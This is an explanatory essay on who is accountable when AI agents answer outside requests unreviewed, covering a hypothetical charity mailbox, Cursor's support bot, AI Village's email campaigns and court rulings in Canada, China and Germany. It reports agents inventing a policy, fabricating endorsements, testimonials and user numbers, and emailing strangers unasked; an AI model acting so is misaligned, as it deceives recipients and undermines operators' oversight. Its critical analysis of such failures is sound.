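# Who answers for an AI service that replies to outside requests with no human in the loop

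## What an unattended answering service is and who stands behind it

An unattended answering service uses an AI system to answer questions from outside people and sends the replies before anyone has read them. The AI system is an agent, meaning a language model that is connected to tools such as search, email and files and takes several steps toward a goal by itself. Customer-support mailboxes are the familiar example, and some organisations are now trying such services in law and medicine. This raises the questions of who is accountable for a reply that nobody read, and what would be gained and lost by having a person read it first.

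Agents are now common in large firms. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent reported scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures are probably too high for business as a whole, since nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular AI use, while the UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that about 35 percent of British firms with ten or more employees used any AI in June 2026. The McKinsey figures also cover agents of every kind, including those that write code under a programmer's supervision, so the share of firms that let an agent send messages to outsiders without human review is presumably smaller.

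### A research mailbox, step by step

A charity, invented for this example, tests household water filters and publishes the results. Its four staff get about two hundred questions a week in their research mailbox, and they have connected an AI agent that replies by itself. The charity is the *operator*, the person or organisation that sets up a service and offers it to others (laws often say "deployer"). It rents its language model from a *model provider*, the company that trained the model. One night the manager of a nursery school writes to ask whether the F20, a filter she is about to buy, removes lead. She is the *requester*. The children who will drink the water and the firm that makes the F20 are *third parties*, people or organisations that neither run nor use the service but are affected by its answers.

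*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a customer-service email agent that works through similar stages, from interpreting the request to sending the response.

The charity's agent starts by reading the question. People often mention the most important fact only in passing. If the manager had mentioned that the kitchen has only a hot tap, an answer based on cold-water tests would have misled her even if every number in it was right. She could prevent this by asking more precisely, but the charity could prevent it more reliably by having the agent ask a follow-up question when a request mentions an unusual use.

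Then the agent identifies the sender by comparing the address and signature with the charity's contact list. Anyone can write to a public mailbox and sign with a false name. If partner laboratories may ask for unpublished results, a stranger posing as one of them may get those results too. Preventing this is almost entirely up to the operator, which decides what the agent can open. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts and found this worry even inside companies. Agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them, so an employee without clearance for health records can reach those records through a colleague's agent.

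The nursery's answer goes wrong during the search. The agent looks through the charity's files for lead tests and finds a good result for the F200, a larger model from the same maker. The charity has never tested the F20. A member of staff could have prevented the mix-up months earlier by labelling the files properly or by limiting the agent to a checked table of products. Searching the web adds other risks, such as outdated pages and pages whose authors have planted instructions for agents. The model provider can train a model to resist such instructions, but the operator chooses whether the agent searches the open web.

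The agent uses the F200 report to draft a friendly paragraph saying that the F20 removes lead and that the charity's own tests confirm it. Nothing in the paragraph reveals the error. Neither the model provider nor the operator could have predicted this particular sentence. But the provider largely determines how often a model makes this kind of mistake and how often it flags its own uncertainty, and the operator could have required every claim to include the exact product name and a link to the report.

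The agent then sends the reply. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a vendor's summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. It reports that irreversible actions made up only 0.8 percent of what agents did through the interface that Anthropic, a model provider, sells to developers. An answering service, however, sends such messages routinely. Only the operator can withhold permission to send, for all replies or for certain kinds.

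Last, the agent writes a log. If the log holds only the text of the reply, the charity will never find out how the error arose. Cheng and colleagues also ask for a record of every action, decision, hand-over to a person and human correction. The charity keeps a good log, which from that night on contains the file name of the F200 report, but nobody opens the log. The nursery buys the F20, and some months later a routine water test finds lead.

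### Three places where a person could have stepped in

*Review before sending* means that a person approves, edits or stops each answer before it leaves. Cheng and colleagues print the activity record of an agent that works this way. After the agent drafts an email, the software pauses the run and waits for the person who started it. In this instance that person asks for a different event date, and the agent rewrites the email. At the charity, a reviewer who read only the draft would probably have approved it, because it was clear and courteous, but one who clicked through to the laboratory report would have seen "F200" at the top of the page. Whether review catches enough errors to justify the hours therefore depends on what the reviewer looks at as well as on how often the agent errs.

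People can also oversee the service while it runs. One method is *escalation*, in which the service hands a case to a person instead of answering. Cheng and colleagues propose fixed rules for the plain cases and a further language-model check for the ambiguous ones. A fixed rule that sent every question about children's health to a member of staff would have caught the nursery's email, if someone had thought of the rule. Another method is a switch that lets a person stop the service. One practitioner interviewed by Elsayed and Jones asked where the "kill switch" was in a chain of agents. A switch helps when an agent starts mailing the whole contact list, because somebody can notice the flood of emails, but it does nothing about a single wrong sentence that goes out at night and looks like all the others.

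The third place is after the reply has gone, in *sampling after sending*, where people check a share of the sent answers to measure and correct errors. If the charity's staff read one reply in ten, they have one chance in ten of seeing the nursery's. They are much more likely to notice if the agent regularly confuses product names, and they can then search the log for everyone who asked about the F20 and write to them. Complaints are an unreliable way to find errors, because a requester who receives a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain until it causes harm.

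Automatic controls seem to be the kind companies want most widely. In a survey of 370 executives that Elsayed and Jones report, 80.2 percent rated safeguards that block an agent when it violates a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 percent rated audit trails that way. The survey measured what executives would like to have, and Elsayed and Jones work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

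### Four things that "responsible" can mean

When the water test comes back, the parents will ask who is responsible, and they may mean several things at once. In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) revise his list for AI in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. A slightly different set of four matters most for the mailbox.

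One is causing the harm. The agent's email, the badly labelled file, and the manager's decision to buy without asking the maker all helped cause it here. Causing harm is not enough by itself to make someone blameworthy.

A second is having had a duty to prevent the harm. The charity invited the public to rely on its answers, so it had to take care over them. The model provider also had some duty to take care in how it built and described its model. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the forward-looking version of this duty "active responsibility". They see a gap in it when engineers or managers attend only to a system's technical benefits and do not regard preventing harm as their job.

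The accountable person must explain what happened, correct it and face the consequences. At the charity this is the director, even if she was on holiday when the email went out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people's ordinary duty to give others their reasons from public agencies' duty to explain their actions to a public forum. AI can weaken both, since a director who cannot reconstruct why the agent wrote what it did can give little explanation.

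Finally, liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It often accompanies accountability, but not always. An insurer may pay the nursery's costs without having caused the harm or owed the children any care, and a director may owe the parents a full account of an error for which no court would award damages.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have seen blame as the most serious problem with machines that act alone. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that some machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual lets the user meet this condition by setting out what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the user. A candle's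 owner is responsible if it burns normally and the house catches fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects using a candle to involve an explosion.

A machine that learns as it works has no such manual. Neither its manufacturer nor its user can foresee what it will do after a month in use, so neither has the control that blame requires. Matthias adds that overall error rates do not help. A charity may know that three replies in a hundred contain a mistake without knowing which three. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a growing class of harms that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

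The charity's agent only partly fits this description. The language model in such a service usually stays the same between releases, so it does not rewrite itself while in use, as Matthias's machines do. But anyone can send the agent any question, so its replies are about as hard to foresee as those machines' behavior. Like them, it also acts out of its makers' sight, and they may learn of a fault only much later.

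Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the gap is older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm to which many people each contributed a little, with no one clearly to blame. This is known as "the problem of many hands". They argue that AI creates new versions of this problem and makes it more opaque. If they are right, part of the gap comes from how an organisation divides its work, and the organisation can narrow it, for example by making one person responsible for the mailbox.

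If the charity wants to plead the gap, a footnote in Matthias's own paper is more damaging to its case. One of his examples is a system that other researchers built to diagnose lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no experienced senior pathologist, such as poor rural areas. In the footnote, he considers having a human expert check each diagnosis, but rejects this because the system is meant for places that have no expert. More generally, he writes that human supervision is sometimes impossible in principle and sometimes impossible for economic reasons. The charity can claim only the economic kind, and only weakly, since four people could read two hundred emails a week. They would rather spend the time on something else, perhaps with good reason, but choosing not to check the emails is a poorer excuse than being unable to.

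The responsibility gap for the mailbox is therefore narrower than the one Matthias describes. It may cover the sentence about the F20, which nobody could have predicted, but not the staff's decision to send replies unread, since they knew some would be wrong. Matthias allows that the maker of a self-adjusting lift may escape blame when the lift works badly one afternoon and still be at fault for selling lifts without a proper warning. How much blame the charity deserves for its decision depends on which errors a reviewer would have caught and how much work the reviewing would have taken.

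Regulators also tend to look to the operator. Elsayed and Jones report that regulators think responsibility should lie with whoever deployed the agent, not with the model's vendor, although practitioners told the researchers that operators find it hard to keep a person watching every agent. Other researchers have proposed ways of sharing responsibility among the parties. All of this depends on someone being able to find the operator. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running years after its owner's death. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself and have a court seize and sell it when the owners stay out of reach. The charity's mailbox is not in that position as long as someone at the charity still pays the bill.

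### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can also fall unfairly on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the driver, but here the technological system is protected at the expense of the human nearest to it. Elish has in mind people such as the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, whose job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency.

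Elish's fullest early example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Control-room staff shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when the reactor was actually losing it. They had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the chain of failures, but had kept the reactor running. The newspapers blamed human error. Elish grants that the staff's actions made the accident worse, but she objects that public blame fell on them and not on the people who had designed the control room and run the plant on the cheap.

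Something similar could happen at the charity after the nursery's complaint. Suppose the director has a junior employee approve every draft before it goes out and gives her two hours a week to do it. With two hundred drafts a week, she has thirty-six seconds for each, and she has no access to the laboratory files. The next time the agent confuses the F20 with the F200, the log will show that she approved the draft, even though she had almost no chance of catching the mistake.

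## Email agents at Cursor and AI Village that sent false or unwanted messages

Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor, operated a support agent that in April 2025 made up a rule and emailed it to a customer, much as the charity's agent made up a test result. Later that year the agents of AI Village, a public experiment, emailed false claims to charities and then unwanted thank-you notes to well-known programmers. Almost none of the AI Village recipients had asked for anything, so those emails are more relevant to what an operator owes outsiders its agents contact than to how agents answer requests.

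### The one-device rule at Cursor

Cursor had started logging customers out whenever they switched devices. One customer, who went by BrokenToasterOven online, wrote to customer support about it, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. "Sam" replied that Cursor was meant to work with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, which quotes the reply from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The email also described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to Goldman (2025) in *A customer support AI went rogue*.

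Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI agent. The customer had little chance of knowing either fact. The email used a human first name. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a bot.

The story spread through Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Some users called the rule "asinine" and threatened to cancel. Goldman writes of a wave of cancellations, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says only that the episode "reportedly" led to some, and neither gives a number.

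Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then answered on Reddit. "Hey! We have no such policy," he wrote, blaming an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised for the confusion and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Goldman described the correction as late, while eWeek described it as quick. By Goldman's dates, it came less than a week after the first post.

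If a bug caused the logouts, Sam's reply also made the bug harder to find, because customers who believe the logouts are deliberate stop reporting them as a fault.

### Why customers believed the rule

People can check many claims without help from whoever made them. A water test, for example, eventually showed that the charity was wrong about the F20. A company's own rules are harder to check because the company sets them. Anysphere could limit a subscription to one device, and customers would normally find out by asking customer support, which is where Sam's answer came from.

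Searching the terms of service would not have shown a customer that the policy was false, because the email presented it as new and the customer could assume the page was out of date. A one-device limit would also have caused the logouts the customer was seeing, so each further logout would have seemed to confirm it. Many software companies limit the number of devices, so the rule would not have seemed unusual.

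eWeek reports that forum users also took the policy at face value, and they were angry because they believed it. They learned that the rule was false from Truell, who knew his company's policies. The error came to light because the rule was unpopular. If Sam had invented a rule that nobody minded, customers would have had no reason to post about it, and Truell might never have heard of it. An invented rule in the customer's favour, like the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot described, may go uncorrected until somebody tries to use it.

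A label saying that an AI wrote the email would have given the customer a reason to ask again, though it would not have shown that the rule was false. The label would have helped only if the second question reached a person, and customers later complained that their questions did not. In *Need help after emailing hi@cursor (sam responded)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user with an urgent problem says that only Sam answered the support address. When the user posted on the forum instead, someone there hid the post from the public list and sent the user back to the same address. Another reply apologises for "the runaround" and offers help.

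A second thread, *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, contains more serious complaints. One customer, in a dispute over more than $2,000, describes a loop of automated or templated emails from "Sam AI" and "Billing Jessica". The name "Sam AI" suggests that customers could by then tell Sam was an AI. Another customer says that a "Billing Support Executive" refused a refund by citing a clause that isn't in the terms of service. These complaints are unverified and come from angry customers, and a human employee can misquote a contract too. If the second account is accurate, though, the refusal closely repeated the April error, this time with the customer's money at stake. The staff member who closed the thread wrote that the forum team had no access to billing systems and told customers to email about billing problems.

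Anysphere also went on using AI for support inside the company. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, reports that an AI system handles 80 percent of support tickets from Cursor's employees. That figure does not cover customers. Employees are easier to serve because they can ask a colleague if they get a strange answer about company policy.

### AI Village's emails to charities and journalists

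Sage, an American non-profit, started AI Village in April 2025 by giving four agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. By September the agents had raised $1,984, according to Hawking in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*. Sage later added more agents, changed the goal from time to time and gave each agent its own email account. Anyone can follow the agents' activity on the project's website.

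In the autumn Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, built an online tool that checks whether a person qualifies for benefits. That agent and three others running on different Claude models then began emailing non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to promote the tool. For another goal, creating a popular daily puzzle, the agents copied the New York Times game Connections and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

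In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Sage's own account of these emails, Tekofsky counts about 300 attempts in two weeks and finds that most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

Many of the false claims grew out of one misreading. The only NGO to answer was Heifer International, which works against hunger and poverty. Two of its representatives replied separately, and both said no. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that they could use this as "social proof". The agents exaggerated this claim over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when another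 agent had run that test. The Haiku 4.5 agent wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and it made up one or two other NGOs that were supposedly about to join.

The Opus 4.1 agent had correctly understood the rejection it received. Its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, yet it wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". Tekofsky found no statement in the agents' recorded reasoning that they intended to deceive anyone. She suggests the models engaged in "doublethink", holding two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

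The emails about the puzzle contained false claims that no such misunderstanding explains. Most of the agents were accurate at first but began to make things up after five to ten emails. They claimed that teachers were using the puzzle as a daily warm-up and that healthcare organisations had deployed it nationwide. One agent wrote testimonials from people who did not exist and invented user numbers. The only reason it recorded for the numbers was that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance".

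The choice of model seems to have mattered, though the samples are small. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar false endorsements, while one running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven that Tekofsky judged truthful. All of these models date from 2025, so the error rate is weak evidence about newer ones. A false claim could spread as the Heifer one did in any answering service whose agents share notes. One agent misreads a document and records the mistake in the shared memory, and later replies repeat it with more confidence. As with the F200 report, a reviewer would have had to look beyond the draft to catch the false claim, in this case to the two refusals in the agents' inboxes.

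### The Christmas emails

On December 22 the agents received a new goal, to do "random acts of kindness". An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, according to the instructions on the project's website (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025).

The agents counted the thank-you emails they sent. For each one, they checked that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the email appeared in the Sent folder. The count was 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. For Christmas Day, AI Digest's summary lists only one confirmed warm reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business. A Claude model wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.

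One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Willison (2025) reconstructed how it came about from transcripts that the website loads. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In its notes over the next six minutes, the agent checked whether the recipient, subject and text were in place and whether the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59, but did not consider whether Pike would want the email.

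Pike replied on Bluesky that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. The email had thanked him for work he had done, and it had a notice at the bottom that he was dealing with an AI system. It was therefore accurate and disclosed its source, unlike Sam's email, but it was still unwelcome to Pike, who had never asked for it.

Others objected too. Dan Abramov, a software developer, wrote that spamming people was "not actually a 'kindness'" and asked the agent to confirm that it had raised the matter with the other agents. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." AI Digest's summary places both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but in Willison's log, the agents emailed van Rossum at about 18:28 and Pike a quarter of an hour later. The summary's time is probably wrong, and it is unclear whether the agents had received any complaints when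 they wrote to Pike.

### Willison's objection and Sage's defence

Willison thought that Sage's November post about false claims had missed the point. (He quotes an earlier version, in which the agents had "sent" the 300 emails. The text now reads "attempted to send".) He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that he objected to letting them email strangers "without any human review". He thought only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

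Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that Sage wants to learn how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which require contact with the outside world. He thought the emails had probably wasted very little of anyone's time. He also called it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

Binksmith's argument is a fair reason for giving agents email accounts, but a weaker one for letting them send email without approval. Someone at Sage could have read each draft and still learned what the agents wanted to send and to whom. Approval would have changed the experiment somewhat, since the agents would have reacted to refusals. Reading even three hundred short emails, at half a minute each, would have taken only two and a half hours. The recipients would have lost nothing by waiting, because nobody was expecting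 a thank-you note, whereas a person who asks an answering service a question may need the reply that night. Checking the facts would have given the reviewer no reason to stop the email to Pike, so the reviewer would have had to judge whether to write to him at all.

Sage could not have predicted that an agent would email Rob Pike. Matthias bases the responsibility gap on this kind of ignorance. But Sage had known since November that its agents emailed strangers and that most of those emails contained falsehoods. Binksmith conceded that Sage "probably should have made this prompt change sooner", when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty.

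The change he meant was an instruction not to send unsolicited email. On December 26, less than a day after the email to Pike, Sage barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents then began preparing contributions to other people's software projects, and 37 minutes later Binksmith also banned unrequested code and comments on GitHub. Willison at first thought an instruction was too weak and would have preferred Sage to switch off the email accounts. He then realized that this would not be enough alone, because agents that could browse freely could register for email elsewhere. Later that day the agents built a web page where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve it and were still waiting when the day's session ended.

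### How the two operators found and corrected the errors

At Cursor, customers pointed out the rule and a founder recognised it as false. Sage's own staff found the made-up claims in AI Village's autumn emails by reading what the agents had written. Tekofsky mentions no recipient who challenged the claims about Heifer, although an NGO could have checked them by asking Heifer. She does describe a follower of the project who wrote to tell an agent that the outreach emails and advertising pages it had reported for its online shop did not exist. The Christmas emails needed no checking, since Pike knew at once that he did not want the one he received. His screenshot shows that he was viewing it within about four hours.

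The false rule at Cursor lasted at most a few days after it became public, though Sam may have sent it to other customers earlier. Sage exposed the claims about Heifer in a post on November 21 but did not mention any correction to the people who had received them. Some of those people may still believe that Heifer uses the tool. The agents could still email strangers for another five weeks after the post.

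Truell apologised to his customers. Binksmith acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" and admitted that Sage had acted late, but he did not apologise in the part of his reply that Willison quotes. Truell withdrew the rule and had the logouts investigated, and Sage gave its agents new instructions. Neither operator announced that a person would read emails before they went out.

Outsiders also struggled to work out whom to hold accountable. Sam's email pointed to the right company but hid that an AI had written it. The email to Pike disclosed the AI, but the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. He called the name a bad design choice. RNZ (2026), in an article from ABC News, describes a similar problem with "Alex Rivera", a fictional person whose name appeared on information from an AI, and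 asks how anyone could hold such a sender accountable. A requester needs to know both that an AI wrote the reply and which organisation answers for it.

Sage's public transcripts let Willison find out by the next day which agent had written to Pike, how it had found the address and what goal it was pursuing. Cursor's customers had only Truell's account of what had gone wrong. Those customers had an audience of other programmers, and Pike is famous among programmers, but the manager of the nursery school had no such audience.

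## Court rulings on wrong automated answers in Canada, China and Germany

Between February 2024 and May 2026, a Canadian tribunal, a Chinese court and a German court each ruled on a false answer from an automated system. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay its customer, the Chinese court found that an app company owed its user nothing, and the German court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers. The outcomes differed mostly because the complainants had different relationships with the operators and asked for different things.

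### Moffatt's claim against Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which said that customers could not apply after travelling.

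Moffatt paid full price, C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt applied within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but no refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims quickly and informally.

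Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Taken literally, Air Canada's argument went further than Rivers's reading, since it would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff told customers. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

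### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had not named a legal ground for the claim. Rivers treated it as *negligent misrepresentation*, the civil wrong of harming someone by carelessly giving them false information that they rely on. A claimant must prove five things.

Moffatt's claim depended on Air Canada owing Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found in one sentence that it did, because Moffatt was a consumer and the airline was selling a service. The water-filter charity sells nothing to the nursery school, so a court would need some other ground to find that it owed the school a duty.

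The statement also had to be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's web page contradicted the chatbot, and an airline employee had admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading.

Moffatt then had to show that Air Canada had been negligent, meaning that it had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Rivers found that the airline had not taken such care, largely because it explained so little. It argued that the correct rule was on the linked page, but it did not explain why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers did not say what reasonable care would have required, so an operator cannot tell from the decision whether regular tests of the chatbot would have been enough or whether someone should have been reading its answers.

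The fourth element is *reasonable reliance*, which means the claimant acted on the statement and had good enough reason to. Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot, since Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and applied for it promptly. He found this reasonable because a customer cannot know that one section of a company's website is accurate and another is not. The customers who believed Cursor's invented device rule were in much the same position.

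Finally, the reliance had to cause a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers used the C$380 that its employee had given by phone.

### The award of C$812.02 and what it can establish

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. Two sums in the decision are each wrong by C$10 in the airline's favour, so the fares and taxes Rivers lists actually give a difference of C$670.88.

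The decision settles the dispute between Moffatt and Air Canada but does not bind other courts. Moffatt could have enforced it through the Provincial Court like any order of that court. Rivers decided on written evidence, without an oral hearing, and the airline gave him little argument to test his reasoning against. Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem in an exchange on a mailing list for legal scholars (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

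Kelvin Low asked in the same exchange what the airline's contract terms had been and whether they would hold against a consumer. The decision does not settle either question, because Air Canada claimed that its tariff, which sets out its conditions, protected it but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. The case therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

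It is also unclear whether the case involved a language model. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on liability for pre-programmed tools. But Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been a pre-programmed tool. If so, somebody at the airline probably wrote the wrong sentence, and the airline could remove it by editing the script. The operator of a language model has no such script, because the model generates each answer anew.

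Rivers's reasoning did not depend on the technology, however, which may be the most useful thing about the decision. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, he needed little law specific to AI, because duty, care, reliance and loss were enough to decide the case. The sum at stake gives an airline little financial reason to have a person read every chatbot answer. But the airline still has a reason to correct an error that a customer has reported, because the correction helps every later customer and other customers could bring the same claim.

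### The promise of ¥100,000 in Hangzhou

In March 2025 a man identified as Liang signed up for a general-purpose chat app run by the company that had developed its language model. On June 29 he asked about applying to a university, and the app gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, its replies repeated that the campus existed and offered him ¥100,000 if the information was wrong. After he entered admissions information from the university's website, the app produced a reply that acknowledged the error and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, but for only ¥9,999, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) in the Chinese legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao.

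The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. The court announced on December 29, 2025 that the judgment was in force, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. A Mondaq article by the law firm Gowling WLG describes the error as a wrong campus address and dates the ruling to January 2026, after that announcement. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026.

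In Liang's lawsuit, the court considered whether a company has to keep a promise its model made up, and gave four reasons why this company did not. First, an AI system is not a legal person, so it can neither make a promise of its own nor act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. Second, the company had not used the model as a tool to set or announce a promise. Third, ordinary social expectations and business customs did not yet give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer. Fourth, the company had never indicated that it wanted to be bound by what the model wrote.

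The first reason applies to every AI system, but the other three depend on the circumstances. A shop that sets up an agent to offer discounts is using it to announce the shop's own offers. A customer has much better reason to believe a discount offered by the shop's agent than a ¥100,000 payment offered by a chat app.

### Why the court treated the model as a service

The court also had to decide whether Liang needed to prove that the company was at fault. Under Chinese law, the maker of a defective product can be liable without fault, while a service provider is normally liable only if it was careless. The court classed the app as a service. Chinese rules on generative AI already use that word, and the court added that such an app has no specific use and no workable standard for testing its quality. It also reasoned that the app's information is not usually highly dangerous in itself, that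 the company cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model will write, and that liability without fault might hold back the AI industry.

The argument about foresight resembles the one Matthias used to derive his responsibility gap. The company could control only its precautions, and the court avoided the gap by judging those separately from the sentence about the campus. The argument about industry rests on a policy choice, so a court in a country with other priorities could reject it while agreeing on how language models work.

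The court held that liability requires fault and set out three duties by which to judge it. One is a strict duty to review for illegal and harmful content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case, describes this as a duty to achieve a result, so a company is at fault if its service generates such content.

The company must warn users, in a place they will notice, that the answers may be wrong. When a user's important interests are at stake, it must also give a direct warning at that moment. The app had notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the screen where Liang typed his questions, and the court found these sufficient.

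The company must take the technical measures usual in its industry to improve accuracy, but it does not have to guarantee a correct answer. According to CTILS, the court would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. The company had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The charity's agent also looks up documents, yet it mistook the F200 report for one on the F20, so an operator can meet this duty and still send wrong answers.

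Liang would probably have lost even if the company had been careless. He said the false information had made him miss the chance to apply and led to expenses for checking it and suing, but he gave the court no evidence of any loss. The court also found that the error had not materially affected his decision about applying. King & Wood Mallesons considers it an open question what a Chinese court would require of a company whose chatbot had contributed to a death or psychological harm.

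### Google's summary about two publishers

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above the ordinary search results. In January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices for services nobody had ordered and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unconnected companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

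The publishers were third parties because they had not asked Google anything. On February 2 their lawyers sent Google a letter and an email. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form. They filled it in, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar text. On February 24 Google asked for more information.

The publishers applied for an interim injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I granted most of their requests (LG München I, 2026). Google may not repeat certain claims, including those about scams and subscription traps, and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court rejected two requests, one because the publishers had not shown that a claim about their working with a debt collector was false, and the other because the claim did not appear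 in the overviews. Google has to pay 80 percent of the court costs.

### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

Germany's highest civil court has held that search engines have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation of the law. The court reasoned that they merely help people find what others have published, and that the internet would be hard to use without them. Google argued that this protection also covered the overviews.

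The Munich court disagreed. The overview used its own words and structure, and ended with advice to readers. Most importantly, it made claims that none of the linked pages contained, such as the connection between the publishers and the dubious companies. The court attributed the claims to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence how it worked. It added that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the false claim ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

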